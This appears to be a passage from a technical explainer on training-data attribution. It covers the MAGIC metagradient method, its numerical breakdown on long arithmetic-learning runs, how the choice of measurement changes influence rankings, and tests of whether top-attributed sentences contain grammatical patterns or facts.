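The earlier loss with a hump, ¼(θ² − 1)², is an extreme case. Gradient flow starts at −0.0005, just left of the top of the hump, and the altered run downweights an example with loss θ by 0.001. At time 5 the response gives a predicted increase in θ of 0.146, and the true increase is 0.147. By time 15 the original run has settled at −1 and the altered run at 1, so the true change is 2. The predicted change is then 0.0005, because the response describes only how the minimum at −1 would move.

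### Fixing the run

Instead of averaging out the noise, Ilyas and Engstrom eliminate it by fixing every random choice, including the starting point and the batches. In ordinary training, the error of any prediction has two parts:

expected squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcomes.

No attribution method can reduce the variance, but fixing the random choices makes it zero.

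Fixing them also changes what is being estimated. In the earlier three-step run on 1, 2 and 9, the effect of removing the 9 depended on the batch order. A method that estimates the average effect over all orders gives the same estimate for every run. MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, estimates the effect for the order the run used.

MAGIC uses the REPLAY algorithm described earlier to compute the exact derivative of the measurement with respect to each example's weight. This derivative is a metagradient, a gradient taken through the whole training procedure. MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a set of examples by adding up their individual predicted effects, so one metagradient is enough to make predictions for any subset. In the retraining test, a removed example gets a weight of zero but keeps its place in the batch, so the remaining examples appear at the same steps as before.

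Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with TRAK and with influence functions based on EK-FAC. When they removed random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on a small residual network, while the other methods reached about 0.25. When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B to follow instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the other methods did no better than chance. The other methods stayed below 0.4 on all the tasks, including fine-tuning GPT-2. MAGIC's predictions were also roughly the right size, whereas those of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by more than a factor of ten.

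The comparison is a little unfair to influence functions. TRAK and EK-FAC don't take the order of the batches into account, so they can't predict effects that depend on it, but a test with fixed seeds includes those effects in the results they are scored on. Removing 1% of the data is also an easier case for a derivative than removing half. MAGIC's score fell as the removed share rose to 20%, which Ilyas and Engstrom attribute to curvature in how the output depends on the weights. Still, the result shows that a linear prediction in these networks can be almost perfect for small removals if it uses the derivative of the actual run, which rules out one pessimistic explanation of the fragility study.

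MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for every test question, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of questions, while that of TRAK and EK-FAC hardly grows. For one CIFAR-10 test image, MAGIC took 15 minutes on a single processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) collects the metagradients for many questions into an influence matrix, which records the effect of every training example on every question.

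The output must also change smoothly with the example weights. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition, and finding a variant that does can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it was often enough to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't measure the influence of the data used in those first steps.

### A model learning arithmetic

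Fine-tuning runs are short compared with training a language model from scratch. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on 86- and 152-million-parameter models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web, and the other half was synthetic problems in four forms: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and short pieces of code. The training problems combined operations in ways such as multiplying and then adding, and the test was 200 problems that add and then multiply. The main 152-million-parameter model solved all 200 after a third of its training.

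MAGIC failed on a complete run of the smaller model. The derivative that the backward pass carries from step to step grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, that growth multiplies it by more than 10⁵², but a 32-bit floating-point number can't exceed about 3 × 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. The largest finite score was 5.5 × 10³⁰, which is far too large to be a credible prediction of the change in loss.

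Higher numerical precision wouldn't have made the scores useful. If the gap between two runs grows by 0.45% per step, a gap of one millionth reaches 1 after about 3,100 steps. Long before the end of training, the runs would be so far apart that the loss would have a different shape around each, and the linear approximation would no longer hold. The derivative keeps growing because it describes an infinitesimal gap, which never gets large enough to break the approximation.

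Lee and colleagues then capped the size of the running derivative during the backward pass. This made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.17 on one seed and 0.22 on another. Each figure comes from 12 retrained subsets and has a standard error of about 0.3, so neither is good evidence that the scores predict anything.

The scores predicted retraining much better over short stretches of training. For the larger model, the researchers started from a saved checkpoint, trained for 100 more steps on new text, and attributed the result only to the text in those steps. They tested the scores by repeating the 100 steps 48 times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the text blocks. From checkpoints where the model solved 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the problems, the median LDS was 0.99, 0.86, 0.99 and 0.99, respectively. A dot product between gradients at the starting checkpoint scored 0.21 and 0.13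 on the two 100-step windows tested at this model size. They had no results for influence functions, so we can't tell from this study how much of MAGIC's advantage a damped inverse Hessian would recover.

The optimiser's settings strongly affected the scores. Adam divides each parameter's step by √v, where v is a running average of the squared gradient. The derivative of √v is 1/(2√v), which grows without limit as v approaches zero. The usual remedy is to divide by √(v + c) for a small constant c, which keeps the derivative at most 1/(2√c). Lee and colleagues call c "damping", but it is unrelated to the constant that influence functions add to the Hessian. On the 86-million-parameter model, short-window scores were infinite or undefined with c = 0, but had an LDS of 0.96 with c = 10⁻⁶.

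A larger c would make the derivative even smoother, but with c = 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻² the model never learned to solve any test problems, probably because c also slows training. If a parameter's gradients are around 10⁻⁴, Adam normally divides by about 10⁻⁴. With c = 10⁻⁴ it divides by about 0.01, so the parameter moves a hundred times more slowly. With another optimiser, Muon, the model did learn, and the LDS was 0.84 on a short window. But no setting that Lee and colleagues tried produced both a capable model and stable scores for the full run.

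The batch size and the number of steps also mattered, as these results for the smaller model show.

| Blocks of text per step | Steps | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25 | 0.90–0.99 |
| 256 | 100 | 0.57–0.94 |
| 256 | 200 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 400 | −0.08 |
| 128 | 100 | 0.85 |

With 64 blocks per step, the LDS was 0.08. The windows with the largest batches were also the shortest, so we can't conclude that larger batches make the scores valid. Running the smaller model for 100 steps at 512 blocks would have separated the effects of batch size and window length, but Lee and colleagues didn't do this.

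The scores also applied to only one run. The researchers compared scores for individual blocks between seeds and found rank correlations of 0 to 0.08. If each score is the sum of an effect common to all runs and an independent effect specific to one run, a correlation of 0.08 means that the common effect accounts for 8% of the variance. Even a perfect estimate of the common effect would then have a correlation of only √0.08, or 0.28, with the scores from any single run. This could partly explain why TRAK and EK-FAC scored low in Ilyas and Engstrom's fixed-seed tests, although the models in those tests may be more consistent between runs than models learning arithmetic.

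The four forms of arithmetic had more stable effects than individual blocks did. Worked examples and isolated facts were at least twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the text overall, and also among the most harmful 5%. Lee and colleagues deleted each form in turn and trained for eight passes over the remaining text. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the test problems, compared with 148 after deleting the same number of random blocks. Without isolated facts, it solved 126, and deleting code or verbal descriptions had smaller effects. The four forms ranked in the same order by these losses as they did in the helpful 5%, but two random rankings of four items would match one time in 24. The worked examples also used the same format as the test, so their effect may partly reflect the format rather than the arithmetic.

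### Which effect a score estimates

Attribution methods can also disagree because they estimate different quantities. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that an influence has no definite value until we specify three things: the behaviour we measure, the change we make to the training data, and the training that follows the change. Retraining from scratch, repeating a run with the same seed and the proximal Bregman response function are three choices for the training that follows.

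To separate this problem from approximation error, Li and colleagues used a regularised logistic regression model of clothing images, for which they could compute each quantity accurately. Even then, the effect of a single gradient step on an example was almost uncorrelated with the effect of reweighting the example and training to the new minimum. Rankings by the test loss also differed from rankings by the logit, the model's raw output for the correct class.

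The last difference is easy to reproduce by hand. Suppose removing example A raises every class's logit by 1, and removing example B raises only the correct class's logit, by 0.5. Measured by the correct class's logit, removing A has twice the effect of removing B. But adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so removing A has no effect on the loss, while removing B lowers it.

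This choice can decide which method looks best. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 after giving 20% of the images wrong labels, then ranked the training images by their estimated harm to predictions on a trusted set. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every mislabelled image ranks above every correctly labelled one and about 0.2 for a random order. The hard margin is the output for the correct class minus the largest output for any other class.

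| Measurement | Gradient dot product | TracIn | Influence function (LiSSA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Logit of the correct class | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Hard margin | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.59 |

Influence functions appear much better than TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over training, if we measure only the loss, and much worse if we measure only the logit. The choice of measurement also affected the results of retraining. Removing the 10% of images that TracIn ranked as most harmful raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when it used the logit, but by only 1.1 points when it used the loss. The influence function did best with the hard margin, which gave a gain of 2.2 points.

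A similar pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B, a language model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on science questions. Some training examples had wrong answers, and others had explanations for different questions. Measurements based on the answer identified the wrong answers well, with areas of 0.64 to 0.94, while the loss on the explanation reached only 0.11 to 0.13. The gradient dot product identified the mismatched explanations better with the explanation loss (0.60) than with the answer margin (0.24).

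These experiments show that a benchmark based on the loss alone can be misleading. They don't establish which method most accurately estimates the quantity it targets, because Li and colleagues had exact effects to compare with only for the small controlled models. Mislabelled images are also a special case, since a method can find them reliably and still misjudge how much each one changed the model.

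### Finding the relevant text

*Under the Influence* instead tests whether the highest-scoring training sentences contain the property that the model had to learn. The researchers trained GPT-2-type language models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns, they used a parser to find the training sentences with that pattern, and trained a second model without them. They kept only the test questions that the first model answered correctly and the second didn't.

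Each question paired a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and the model had to give the grammatical one a higher probability. Random guessing would be right half the time. These are the accuracies for the largest training set.

| Pattern | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | All data | Pattern removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars | There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% |
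| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore | I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself | The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% |
| Wh-islands | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% |

Removing the sentences brought accuracy close to chance or below it for three of the patterns. Accuracy on the first pattern stayed well above chance, perhaps because the filter missed some sentences.

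Facts were harder to isolate. Of 7,731 facts in the test set, 3,221 had at least ten mentions of both entities together in a Wikipedia training set. A model trained on the full set learned 20.5% of those, and one trained without the supporting sentences still learned 17.3%. The first model learned 261 facts that the second didn't. With a broader collection of training text, there were only 52 such facts.

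The researchers compared three approximations, all using compressed gradients. GradSim compares the directions of two gradients without correcting for curvature. TrackStar estimates the curvature from products of the compressed gradients, and K-FAC approximates it with two small matrices per layer. The baseline was BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that ranks sentences by the words they share with the query and doesn't use the model. For each question, the researchers ranked training sentences by their score for the right version minus their score for the wrong one, and counted how many of the top ten had the pattern.

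For quantifiers after "there", up to 86% of the top ten did. The best results were about 50% for wh-islands and negative polarity items and 30% for reflexives. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both entities in the broader collection, and 26% in Wikipedia. Of the three approximations, K-FAC was best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar was best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. BM25 found reflexives perfectly and matched the best approximation on wh-islands, but did worse on everything else.

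BM25's perfect score on reflexives suggests that these percentages don't measure how accurately a method predicts retraining. The two versions of a reflexive question differ in one word, such as "himself" or "herself", so a keyword search can find sentences with the right word without any information about their effect on the model. Removing a sentence that has the pattern can make no difference, because thousands of others teach the same thing.

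A sentence without the pattern can also affect the model. Many of K-FAC's apparent mistakes were related to the question. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities. Some of these may have helped the model learn the fact. Others probably ranked highly because the researchers rescaled every gradient to the same length, which gives more weight to a single name in a very short sentence.

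To find out whether such sentences matter, we would have to remove them and retrain. The researchers removed whole patterns rather than the highest-scoring sentences, and used a single seed for each model. They cite a 2026 study by Dai and colleagues that made the more direct comparison, on 15 grammatical patterns and less text. In that study, removing the most influential sentences that lacked the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing an equal number at random.
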